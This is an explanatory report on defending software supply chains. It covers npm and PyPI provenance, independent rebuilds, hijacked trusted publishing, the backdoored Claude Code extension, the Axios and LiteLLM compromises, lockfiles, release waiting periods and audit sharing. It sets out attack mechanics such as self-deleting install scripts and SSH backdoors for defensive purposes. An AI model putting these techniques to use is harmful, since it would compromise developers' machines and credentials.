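A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which repository, commit and build workflow produced a package. On npm, a project can have GitHub's build service produce the package, and a public log run by the Sigstore project records the attestation. If the build service is sound, the attestation proves that a specific workflow in a specific repository produced a file with this exact hash, but not that the file contains only what was in the commit, because a workflow can download or rewrite files before it builds the package.

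The commit itself can also be misleading. In *No Snake Oil*, a study of Python packages, Dietrich and White (2026) give the example of freezegun 1.5.2, whose attestation named the commit that started the release workflow. The workflow then made another commit to update the version number, so a rebuilding tool that followed the attestation produced version 1.5.1.

A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, when someone else repeats it from the same source. Reproducibility is a property of the project's build process, so to verify a particular download, someone still has to repeat the build and compare the resulting file with the download.

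An independent rebuild is that repetition, carried out on machines that the package's author doesn't control. Dietrich and White express the expectation behind it as:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

If the sources are the same and the outputs differ, at least one of the builds used or added something else. This may be malware, but it is usually a timestamp or a different version of a build tool. If the outputs match, an attacker who tampered with the original build must have tampered with the second one in the same way. Dietrich and White also propose a looser test, which allows the outputs to differ in ways that cannot affect how the program behaves.

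Rebuilding a binary from its source gives stronger evidence of its origin than an attestation does, because the user doesn't have to trust the original build service. Neither provides evidence that the source is free of malicious code.

### How often outsiders can rebuild a package

To repeat a build, an outsider has to find the right commit, tools, settings and commands. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an outsider can do this by trying to rebuild the latest versions of 34,005 packages from four registries. Their program used only the published package, its registry entry and its public repository. It searched for the commit, worked out the build tools, rebuilt the package with the standard commands, and compared the result with the published file.

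The program counted three kinds of result as a match. The two files could be identical, they could differ only in packaging details such as timestamps, or the remaining differences could lie in documentation and metadata that never run. For packages without attestations, the results were as follows:

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% |
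| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% |

For npm, combining the two rates shows that only a little over a quarter of these packages matched. A better rebuilding program would probably match more. The study also left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. The high figure for Crates.io isn't evidence about binaries, because that registry distributes source code, which the user's machine compiles.

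Packages with attestations did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, and 73.2% of those matched. This was mostly because the projects that issue attestations also have tidier builds. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, the share that matched fell by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and it rose slightly on RubyGems. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation, depending on the registry.

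Compiled packages are much harder to rebuild. Solarin and colleagues found that wheels with compiled extensions matched far less often than pure-Python wheels, and that npm packages built with node-gyp had match rates near the bottom for their registry. Small differences in tools can be enough to prevent a match. The Python package tidesurf was originally built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C. The project didn't specify an exact version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C code before any compiler had run.

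Dietrich and White excluded compiled packages. Of 12,180 releases of popular Python packages, they removed 1,731 (14%) because these contained binaries that neither of their two rebuilding tools can build. The tools were Google's OSS Rebuild and Oracle's Macaron. Oracle employs two of the study's authors and partly funded the study. Among the remaining, pure-Python releases, Macaron rebuilt 68.0% and OSS Rebuild 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published wheel. Among rebuilds whose source code they had confirmed, Dietrich and White could match 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's with the looser test.

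These results leave a gap for native binaries, where tracing would be most useful. A reviewer who can't rebuild a pure-Python package can still read the wheel, which contains the code that will run. A native binary is much harder to read, and a rebuild is also less likely to work.

Native code can be reproduced, however. Debian and Nix compile large amounts of C and C++, and Solarin and colleagues point to the high rates of reproducible builds reported for both. These projects build packages on their own infrastructure and record the tools and dependencies, whereas an author on npm or PyPI may compile a binary on a laptop and upload only the result. Solarin and colleagues recommend that build services record the missing details automatically and include them in the package.

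OSS Rebuild, working from outside the projects, tries to make up for the missing records. It infers how to build popular packages from npm, PyPI and Crates.io, rebuilds them and publishes signed results. People help when the automatic method fails. Solarin and colleagues tested it on 600 widely used packages, half of which it already supported. Its rebuilds matched 158 of them (26%), while those from their own program matched 331 (55%). Even among supported packages, OSS Rebuild matched only 46% on npm, 27% on Crates.io and 26% on PyPI. The testers made the rival program, and they accept that OSS Rebuild may do better with settings they didn't use. Some of its failures look easy to fix. Dietrich and White found 343 releases that it couldn't process because it expected a folder name with slightly different capitals, dashes or spelling.

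At these rates, a failed match is weak evidence of tampering. Dietrich and White warn that if a company investigated every rebuild that wasn't identical, its engineers would soon start ignoring the alerts. A successful match is much more informative, so rebuilds are better for clearing packages than for showing that they were tampered with.

### Valid provenance for a malicious release

An attacker who can change a project's source can get a valid attestation for malware. This happened in September 2026 to dforge-mcp, an MCP server on npm, according to a report by the security company CloudSEK that Infosecurity Magazine covered.

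The project used trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package. The workflow then receives a credential that lasts only minutes, so the maintainer doesn't have to store a long-lived token that someone could steal. On 9 September an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and could push to the main branch. The attacker changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. The first malicious version broke installation, but the second, 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes.

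The new code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. It ran only when someone launched the server, so installing the package alone did no harm. The line started a four-stage chain, ending in a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. CloudSEK named this loader GHAPPIER.

The attestation was accurate and named the attacker's commit. An independent rebuild from that commit would also have contained the loader. CloudSEK concluded, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The AsyncAPI releases also had valid attestations. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an attacker took over keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, in August 2026, and its malicious releases had valid attestations too.

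Provenance still makes such attacks easier to investigate. The attacker had to put the malicious code and the changed workflow in the project's repository, and the attestation pointed to the commit. Someone who uploads a package from a laptop with a stolen token leaves no such record. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever anyone changes what triggers a release workflow, which would have given 14 minutes' warning in this case.

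Trusted publishing also has a drawback, because anyone who can push to the repository may be able to publish the package. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) describes staged publishing, a remedy npm has offered since May 2026. The workflow puts a new version in a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This would stop an attacker who had only push access, if the project had restricted its workflow to staged releases. It would be less reliable if the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer, and CloudSEK suspects that the dforge-mcp attack began with malware on a developer's machine.

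In October 2026 another weakness in trusted publishing became public. npm had identified the trusted repository only by its name, `owner/repository`. GitHub also sends npm permanent numbers for the owner and the repository, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security tested the whole attack on their own package and repositories. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

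A release published this way has a valid attestation that names the attacker's repository. But that repository now has the name npm was configured to trust, so a user who compares only the name with earlier attestations would see nothing wrong. The user would have to compare GitHub's permanent ID numbers to notice the change.

GitHub confirmed the flaw on 9 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless someone uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not made clear whether this protects configurations that had already published packages before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether attackers ever used the flaw. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the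 exposed packages. Nothing suggests that the package was malicious, but an agent that checked only for a valid attestation would also have accepted a hijacked version.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Outsiders can't rebuild a closed-source tool, but they can compare a download with the publisher's own copy. This can be useful in attacks like the one on 29 October 2026, when someone distributed a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which brings the company's coding agent into editors based on VS Code.

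The attacker put new code at the start of `extension.js` and left the normal extension after it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the new code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attacker's SSH key to the machine's list of authorized keys and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Remote access failed on many machines because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights.

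Accounts differ on where people downloaded the extension. The security company Phorion discovered it on Open VSX, a marketplace that the Eclipse Foundation runs. OpenSourceMalware also confirmed the malicious code there, according to COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX had a compromised copy.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in a notice that the extension was in its marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor names two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, in the notice's title, as quoted in Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Mynavi News adds that Microsoft had not confirmed any malicious copies on its marketplace or on npm. Cursor is thus the only marketplace operator that has acknowledged distributing the extension,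 and the claim about Open VSX remains contested.

Reading the extension would probably not have exposed the attack, because its code is minified, or compressed by a program into a form that people can barely read. With Anthropic's own build of the same version, the reviewer could have compared the hashes to detect the tampering immediately and compared the text to find the added code. If Anthropic had released no such version, its absence from the company's other channels would have been reason enough to stop. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped because, as Sharma points out, this was the official listing.

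The comparison works only if the second copy comes from a channel the attacker doesn't control. A hash from the marketplace would have matched the malicious file. Cursor had not explained how the attacker published under that name, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. If publishers signed extensions with their own keys and editors checked the signatures, users wouldn't have to make the comparison by hand.

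### When nobody can rebuild the binary

Many tools contain binaries that neither the reviewer nor OSS Rebuild can reproduce. The reviewer first has to find them, and a file's name is a poor guide to what it contains. On Linux and macOS, this command examines the contents of every file in a project's installed npm packages and lists those in the usual executable formats of Linux, macOS and Windows:

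```
find node_modules -type f -exec file {} + | grep -E 'ELF|Mach-O|PE32'
```

It won't find a binary that is compressed or encrypted, as the one in xz was, or one that the tool downloads later.

Sometimes the tool can do without the binary. Recent versions of Node.js include a SQLite database, which might replace the calendar server's compiled one. Some libraries also come as WebAssembly, a compiled format that is still hard to read but can use files and the network only if the surrounding program allows it.

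If the source is public, the user can compile the component and run the result instead of the published binary. The result doesn't have to match the published file, so a missing timestamp or an unknown compiler version no longer matters. pip's `--no-binary` option does this for a named Python package, but it can run the author's build code on the user's machine, which the advice to accept only ready-made wheels is meant to prevent. A sensible compromise is to compile the package once, from the repository, in a disposable container without credentials, and install the result everywhere. For an MCP server, the harness configuration should then start the installed copy instead of using npx to fetch the package again. Debian or Nix may already offer a build of the same component with better records than the one on npm or PyPI.

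For some tools, the reviewer has to use the publisher's binary. The reviewer can compare its hash with that of a copy from the publisher's own site, and check any attestation for the expected repository number, workflow and commit. Comparing the binary with the previous version may also help. New web addresses or names of cloud credentials in a database component need an explanation. Socket learned much of what it reported about sckit from this kind of text in the file, though an attacker can hide it.

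The reviewer can also run the tool with fake credentials and watch which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. A test that finds nothing suspicious proves little, since malicious code may run only under particular conditions. The xz backdoor slowed down logins, but it ran commands only for someone with the attacker's private key.

If none of these checks links the binary to reviewed source code, the user can rely only on TA, the loosest of Miller's bounds on a program's authority, and can tighten it only by restricting what the process can reach.

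## The case for fewer, fixed and older dependencies

Blocking install scripts and tracing binaries don't change a tool's list of packages, but users can also shorten that list, fix the exact version of each package, and refuse releases that are only hours old. The main reason to do so is that users never chose most of the people who can put code on their machines.

### How three dependencies become dozens

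The invented calendar server's author chose its three direct dependencies. The MCP kit's author chose the kit's dependencies, those packages' authors chose theirs, and so on. Several packages often need the same one, so the dependencies form a graph instead of a tree. npm installs a shared package once if one version suits every package that depends on it. Otherwise it installs several versions side by side.

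A few direct dependencies can bring in many other packages. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, analysed metadata for 676,539 npm packages up to April 2018. The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018, when it brought in about 80 packages in total. Developers' use of dependencies differs between languages. The core of Spring, a Java web framework, needed ten other packages, while Express, a JavaScript one, needed 47.

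Anyone who installs a package p has to trust every package that p depends on, directly or indirectly. Zimmermann and colleagues call this set ITP(p), for implicitly trusted packages. The user also has to trust everyone who can publish any of them. If M(q) is the set of accounts with publishing rights to package q, the implicitly trusted maintainers are:

ITM(p) = ⋃ M(q), for every q in ITP(p)

The average npm package relied on 79 packages and 39 maintainers. Popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, but 643 of the 10,000 most popular relied on more than 100. Together, 20 maintainer accounts could affect more than half of npm.

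These figures are eight years old, and the number of maintainers is a minimum because it leaves out people who can publish only through a project's repository. A particular tool may also be far from the average. In an installed project, `npm ls --all` lists every package, and `npm explain debug` shows which packages brought in the `debug` package.

MCP servers seem to follow the same pattern. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted the libraries that servers declare and found strong signs of a "supply-chain monoculture", in which many servers rely on the same few libraries. *Exposed by Design* (2026) compares the ecosystem to early npm, with rapid growth, many single-author packages and little security review. A typical server may therefore be an obscure package built on very popular ones. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026)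 reports that scanners can't reliably find the MCP servers an application uses, because applications don't list them in a file with a standard name, and that no vulnerability database covers them.

### The odds for 39 accounts

Suppose that each of 39 maintainer accounts has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into an attacker's hands, and that these events are independent. The 0.1% is only an illustration. The chance that at least one account falls is:

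1 − 0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.038

That is about 3.8% a year. It would be 2.0% with 20 accounts and 9.5% with 100. When the chance for each account is this small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of accounts, so removing half of them nearly halves it.

Real compromises are not independent, because attackers use one to carry out the next. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began on 19 March 2026 with Trivy, a security scanner. It spread to npm and to another scanner, Checkmarx's KICS, and then to PyPI. The attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM there, a Python library for calling language models from many companies, and three days later did the same with telnyx, a client for a telephone service. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that an API token had leaked through Trivy. The malware collected more credentials from developers'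 machines, which the attackers could use to take over more packages.

This dependence does not by itself make 3.8% too low. If every account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, 3.9%, and it is lower if accounts tend to be compromised together. The 0.1% is the weaker assumption, because when attackers compromise a scanner that many maintainers run, the chance for each of those maintainers rises far above its usual level. Attackers also choose their targets, so an account that can reach 100,000 packages is at greater risk than an average one.

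An attack on a shared dependency can also compromise many servers at once. In the September 2025 attack that Stacklok described, someone with ten servers built on the official MCP kit could have had all ten compromised.

A compromised account harms only people who install a malicious release while it is available. If the release stays up for three hours, a project that resolves its dependencies at one random moment that week has a 3 in 168 chance of picking it up, or 1.8%. A harness that resolves them once a day has a 3 in 24 chance, or 12.5%. Users can reduce the risk by trusting fewer accounts, resolving dependencies less often, or avoiding releases in their first hours.

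### Doing without a package

The easiest packages to remove are those whose functions are now built into the language or runtime. Node.js has a built-in `fetch` function for web requests, which can replace the popular library axios in many programs. JavaScript's `padStart` string method replaces left-pad, a tiny package whose removal from npm in March 2016 broke a large share of the registry's packages.

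left-pad was a micropackage, meaning that it contained only a few lines of code. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that micropackages expose users to certain attacks as much as large packages do. An attacker who takes over a ten-line package can add any amount of code to the next version.

Copying such a package into the project makes sense if the code is short and unlikely to change. Nobody can then alter the copy by taking over the original, and reviewers can see it in the project's own repository. The project must respect the licence, and no tool will report when the original author fixes a bug. Missing a fix hardly matters for a function that pads text, but it can be serious for cryptography or for a parser that reads files from strangers, where people may find serious flaws years later.

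An AI agent can also write a replacement for a small dependency. Two of the packages compromised in the September 2025 attack, chalk and ansi-styles, colour text in a terminal, and an agent can write as much of that as most programs need in a few dozen lines. The replacement is easy to test, and the program no longer depends on the security of several maintainer accounts.

When an agent writes its own version of a package, the project loses the package's maintainers and its other users. A widely used parser has handled years of strange input, and its users report what breaks. The agent's version may have passed only the tests the same agent wrote. If it contains a vulnerability, nobody will publish an advisory, because nobody else runs it. The model may even reproduce a flawed function from an old library, without the name and version number that would let a scanner recognise it. Someone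 on the project also has to read and maintain the new code, so this option is best kept for small functions that don't handle hostile input.

Removing a direct dependency doesn't always make the graph smaller. If the calendar server stopped using `debug` but the kit still depended on it, npm would install it anyway. Comparing the output of `npm ls --all` before and after the change shows which packages were removed. Someone who only uses the server can't edit its dependencies, but can compare the graphs of several servers before choosing one. For a simple task, a short script that calls the calendar service directly may be enough.

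### Fixing versions with a lockfile

The LiteLLM attack shows how many installations take the newest release. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes they were available. PyPI compared this with the library's usual 15 to 20 million weekly installations and estimated that 40% to 50% of all installations did not fix a version. The estimate assumes that traffic was typical during those hours. The number of affected machines is unknown because many of the downloads probably came from build servers that install the same software repeatedly.

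*My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (McMahon, 2026) describes how McMahon used the AI model Claude to confirm the malware in an isolated container before he reported it to PyPI. A ban on install scripts would not have been enough to stop the malware, because LiteLLM version 1.82.8 contained a `.pth` file, which Python executes whenever it starts.

A project with an older LiteLLM version in its lockfile would have kept that version, provided that nobody updated it during the attack. This protection depends on the install command. `npm install` may rewrite a lockfile that doesn't match package.json, whereas `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile records and stops if the two files don't match. Build servers should use `npm ci`, and so should agents that only need to run a project's tests.

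A full lockfile records a hash of each file as well as package names and versions. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` records only names and versions, while `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` also record hashes. The hashes matter because a Python release can contain several files. Someone with a stolen token could once add a new file to an old release, and pip might install it even for a user who had fixed the version. Since July 2026 PyPI has refused new files once a release is 14 days old, but they can still be added to younger releases.

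Published packages also don't normally include their lockfiles. The calendar server's repository may contain one, but npm resolves the server's dependencies again on the user's machine. This weakens Stacklok's advice to name an exact version of an MCP server instead of the latest. Changing `tidy-calendar-mcp` to `tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.2` in the npx configuration pins the server's own code, but a fresh installation could still have picked up the malicious debug or chalk.

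To fix the whole graph, the user can install the server once in a folder of its own:

```
mkdir -p ~/mcp/calendar && cd ~/mcp/calendar
npm init -y
npm install --save-exact tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.2
```

The harness then starts the installed copy:

```
"calendar": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/home/ana/mcp/calendar/node_modules/tidy-calendar-mcp/index.js"],
  "env": { "CALENDAR_TOKEN": "..." }
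}
```

npm writes a lockfile in the folder, and launching the server no longer installs anything. On another machine, `npm ci` recreates the same set of packages.

The usual objection to lockfiles is that they preserve bad versions as well as good ones. A lockfile created during an attack records the malicious release. More often, a lockfile keeps a project on a version with an ordinary vulnerability after the author has fixed it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known vulnerability, and they list locked dependencies among the causes. Agents are unlikely to notice the problem. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that agents almost always install known-vulnerable versions that a project pins.

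The objection is a good reason to update on a schedule and check the lockfile against published advisories, for instance with `npm audit`, but not to go without a lockfile. After an attack, a team can search its lockfiles for the malicious version within minutes, whereas someone who relied on npx has to work out from caches and logs what it installed at the time.

### The Axios compromise

An attacker who publishes through a popular package can reach thousands of projects before anyone reacts. axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, has over 100 million weekly downloads. In March 2026 attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to a convincing Slack workspace. During a video call he installed what looked like a missing update but was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer. The attackers used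 it to steal his npm credentials.

Solar Designer (2026) reproduces Saayman's timeline in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. On 30 March at 05:57 UTC, the attackers published a harmless first version of a package called plain-crypto-js. Just over 18 hours later, at 00:21 on 31 March, they published axios 1.14.1, which depended on a new version of that package. They probably released the harmless version early so that the package wouldn't look brand new when axios started to depend on it.

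Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that the source code of axios 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new line in package.json that added plain-crypto-js, which no axios code imported. This dependency was a copy of the legitimate crypto-js with an added `postinstall` script, which downloaded a trojan for the user's operating system. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean copy, so anyone who later inspected the installed folder would have found no trace of the script.

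Whether a project received the malicious release depended on its version range. These are some of the ranges that Tafani-Dereeper lists, with the result of a fresh installation during the attack:

| Range for axios | Malicious version installed? |
|---|---|
| `0.30.3` | No |
| `~1.13.4` | No |
| `~1.14.0` | Yes, 1.14.1 |
| `^1.13.6` | Yes, 1.14.1 |
| `^0.30.0` | Yes, 0.30.4 |

The `^` prefix, which npm adds by default, allows later minor releases as well as patches. Projects with the narrower `~1.13.4` escaped only because the attackers hadn't published a malicious 1.13 release.

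Outsiders first detected the attack at about 01:00, roughly 40 minutes after the first release. Community members opened issues on GitHub to warn others, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another maintainer lacked the permissions to lock the attackers out and had to contact npm, which removed the releases at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one.

### How much a waiting period stops

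A package manager with a one-day waiting period would have skipped axios 1.14.1 and chosen an older version. To see how often such a delay would help, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed available for a median of 3.1 hours. Where the removal time was known, none stayed available for longer than 2.5 days.

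Santos-Grueiro also compiled a wider census of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages from public advisories. It measures how soon an advisory appeared, which is often later than the removal:

| Waiting period | Reconstructed releases kept out (of 41) | Attacks kept out completely (of 12) | Census versions with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 10 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 11 | 83% |
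| 30 days | 40 | 11 | 90% |

The one release that outlasts every waiting period has no known removal time. For 20 others, the recorded time is only an upper limit, so the true median may be shorter than 3.1 hours. Most of the benefit comes from the first day of waiting. Waiting a week avoids four more releases, from two packages (eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core), in a sample of only 12 attacks. The census suggests a larger gain from a longer wait, but part of that gain reflects the time people take to write advisories.

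Most JavaScript and Python package managers now support a waiting period. The following settings refuse anything younger than seven days in npm, pnpm and uv, a package manager for Python:

```
# npm, in .npmrc (days)
min-release-age=7

# pnpm, in pnpm-workspace.yaml (minutes)
minimumReleaseAge: 10080

# uv, in pyproject.toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P7D"
```

npm added its setting in February 2026 but leaves it off by default. pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default since version 11, but the default is loose, as Santos-Grueiro explains: if no older version satisfies a range, pnpm installs the new one anyway. In the Axios attack only the hours-old version of plain-crypto-js satisfied the range that axios 1.14.1 gave for it, so a loose rule would have allowed it. The user's protection would have come from pnpm choosing an older axios. In recent versions of pnpm, setting the period explicitly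 makes it strict. pnpm then also checks versions already in the lockfile, which helps if an agent or a colleague has just added a release from that morning.

Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has offered a waiting period since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the waiting period by the end of April 2026. The most common choice was seven days. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only motive, the project had acted on a warning from a security checker, which suggests that many developers add a delay only when a tool prompts them. In one repository, the delay had no effect because the setting was written as `default` instead of `default-days`.

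Dependabot's waiting period delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes. If a developer or an agent runs `npm install`, npm can still install a version released in the last hour unless npm has its own waiting period. A waiting period set for a project may not cover MCP servers that the harness starts through npx outside that project.

pnpm has another optional check for releases that outlast the wait. Its `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` setting refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had, for instance if the provenance attestation is missing. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction it flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that survive a one-day wait, although he had to infer that those five lacked attestations. The attackers could have passed the check in 15 of the 17 cases by adding evidence.

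The check also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen were blocked because of one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The check is therefore a modest addition to the waiting period, and its users will have to approve some exceptions.

### Attackers who can wait

The reconstructed attacks hit well-known packages and tried to steal something immediately, which helps people notice. A patient attacker can avoid doing either. The xz backdoor was available for about a month before anyone found it, so a seven-day wait would not have kept it out. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole AWS credentials. The package appeared in March 2021, and nobody exposed it until November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

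An attacker who knows that users wait a week before installing new releases can publish code that does nothing for eight days. The code can also fetch its instructions from a server, as the AsyncAPI loader did, and the attacker can withhold them until enough people have installed the package. Scanners can still find the dormant code during the wait, but without the evidence that malicious behavior would provide.

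The attackers published plain-crypto-js 18 hours early, but they could as easily have published it a month early. Its first version would then have passed any waiting period shorter than a month. They could not age the axios release in the same way, because a release has to be public for its age to count, and people noticed this one within 40 minutes.

This limits how much waiting can help with MCP servers. If only 50 people use the calendar server, a malicious version may stay up for months because no researcher is looking at it. Waiting helps much more with the popular packages that the server depends on, because researchers look at those first. The 2025 attack on debug and chalk hit packages of this kind, and a one-day wait would have helped users of even little-known servers.

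### Who goes first, and what happens to security fixes

Critics object that waiting to install new releases works only if other people install them first. They argue that if everyone waited a week, malware would go unnoticed for that week and then reach everyone at once.

This would be true if only victims found malware, but researchers and companies also scan new releases without using them. An employee of the security company StepSecurity filed two of the early warnings about axios. In the Tensorlake attack of October 2026, detection took 11 minutes. PyPI can automatically quarantine a package when enough trusted reporters flag it. It did so with telnyx, though the first report came 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload.

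The objection is partly right. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from "concerned users", and some of them may have noticed the malware only because they had installed the release. If nobody installed new releases early, scanners would have to find all malware themselves, and they are worst at finding code that stays hidden until someone really uses the package. This is a reason to pay for scanning rather than for an individual to install early, since a user who installs a release in its first hour without examining it contributes little to anyone's safety.

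Waiting also delays security fixes, which is a more serious drawback. A week is a long time if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server. According to PyPI, Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, therefore ignore the waiting period for security updates by default. pip and uv let the user override it for a single command. If a package manager has no automatic exception, someone has to watch for advisories and approve the fix by hand.

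Such an exception should require a published advisory that names the fixed version, because attackers can write "urgent security fix" in their release notes. It should also cover only that version. Santos-Grueiro describes how pnpm's check on evidence of origin blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release that the maintainers had published by hand. A project that responded by exempting all of axios would also have admitted 0.30.4, the attackers' version. Of the 4,516 public repositories he found using the check, 290 exempt whole packages.

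## The case for reading the code, by people and by machines

A waiting period protects users only if somebody examines the new release before the period ends. Waiting, blocking install scripts, checking attestations and pinning versions do not show what the code does once it runs. The AsyncAPI releases had valid attestations and no install scripts, but a reviewer who compared their files with the previous versions would have found an added loader.

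Supporters of review argue that only reading the code gives evidence about its behaviour. In Miller's terms, that evidence can justify BA, the tighter bound on a program's authority. One careful review can also serve everyone who installs the same version of an npm package, because they all get the same file.

### How much code a second person has read

In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined whether other people had reviewed the code in popular packages, using the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Their program, Depdive, compared the published files of two versions, traced each changed line to a commit, and searched GitHub for signs that someone other than the author had reviewed it. It could analyse about three quarters of the updates.

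| Registry | Median lines changed | Median share of changes reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 76 | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm | 25 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI | 77 | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems | 61 | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| All four | 51 | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

Only 9% of the packages had a full review of every update. Small teams often review outsiders' contributions but merge their own changes without review. This is a serious gap because attackers take over maintainers' accounts, as they did in the Axios compromise.

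These figures are four years old and could be off in either direction. Some projects review code outside GitHub, and Depdive can't trace JavaScript generated by a build step, a limitation that affects npm most. On the other hand, almost a third of the commits it counted as reviewed qualified because someone other than the author had merged them, which a person can do without reading the change closely. Of the 96 maintainers who answered Imtiaz and Williams's survey, only one in eight always required a review.

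Even a well-reviewed repository may not contain everything in the package. In 34.7% of npm updates, Depdive found at least one file that was missing from the repository. Most of these files were probably harmless build output, but a reviewer should still read the published package as well as the repository.

### Sharing audits through cargo-vet

Developers don't audit their dependencies mainly because "it is too much work", according to Mozilla's *cargo vet*. To reduce that work, Mozilla's cargo-vet tool lets Rust projects record their audits and reuse each other's. It checks every third-party crate (a Rust package) in a project against the recorded audits and reports any crate they don't cover.

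Each audit is an entry in a text file. These two are for an invented crate:

```
[[audits.tidy-parser]]
who = "Ana <ana@example.com>"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
version = "1.4.0"

[[audits.tidy-parser]]
who = "Ana <ana@example.com>"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "1.4.0 -> 1.4.2"
```

The first entry records a full audit, in which Ana read all of version 1.4.0. The second records a difference audit, in which she read only the changes from 1.4.0 to 1.4.2. cargo-vet combines them and treats 1.4.2 as audited. A difference audit can also go from a newer version to an older one, as an example in Mozilla's *Recording Audits* shows. If Ana finds malware or a serious flaw, she can record a violation for the affected versions instead.

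The criteria are what the auditor checked for, and Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two. A crate is "safe to run" if people can compile, run and test it on their own machines without surprises, such as the crate reading sensitive files, installing software or contacting untrusted addresses. It is "safe to deploy" if it won't introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust crates, shortens these to "no malware" and "no dangerous bugs". Auditors don't have to check all of a crate's logic, so an approved crate may still produce wrong results.

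A project can import another organisation's audits by listing the address of that organisation's audit file. The import doesn't include audits that the organisation has itself imported from others. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that this keeps trust relationships direct and easy to reason about. For example, a project that imports Google's audits has decided to trust Google's auditors, but not the auditors whose work Google imports.

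Few projects could audit everything on the first day, so cargo-vet lets them exempt crates that nobody has read yet. To help projects reduce these exemptions, it ranks the exempted crates by how many lines someone would have to read, as Mozilla's *Performing Audits* describes. It also points out audits by other organisations that would cover crates the project hasn't audited.

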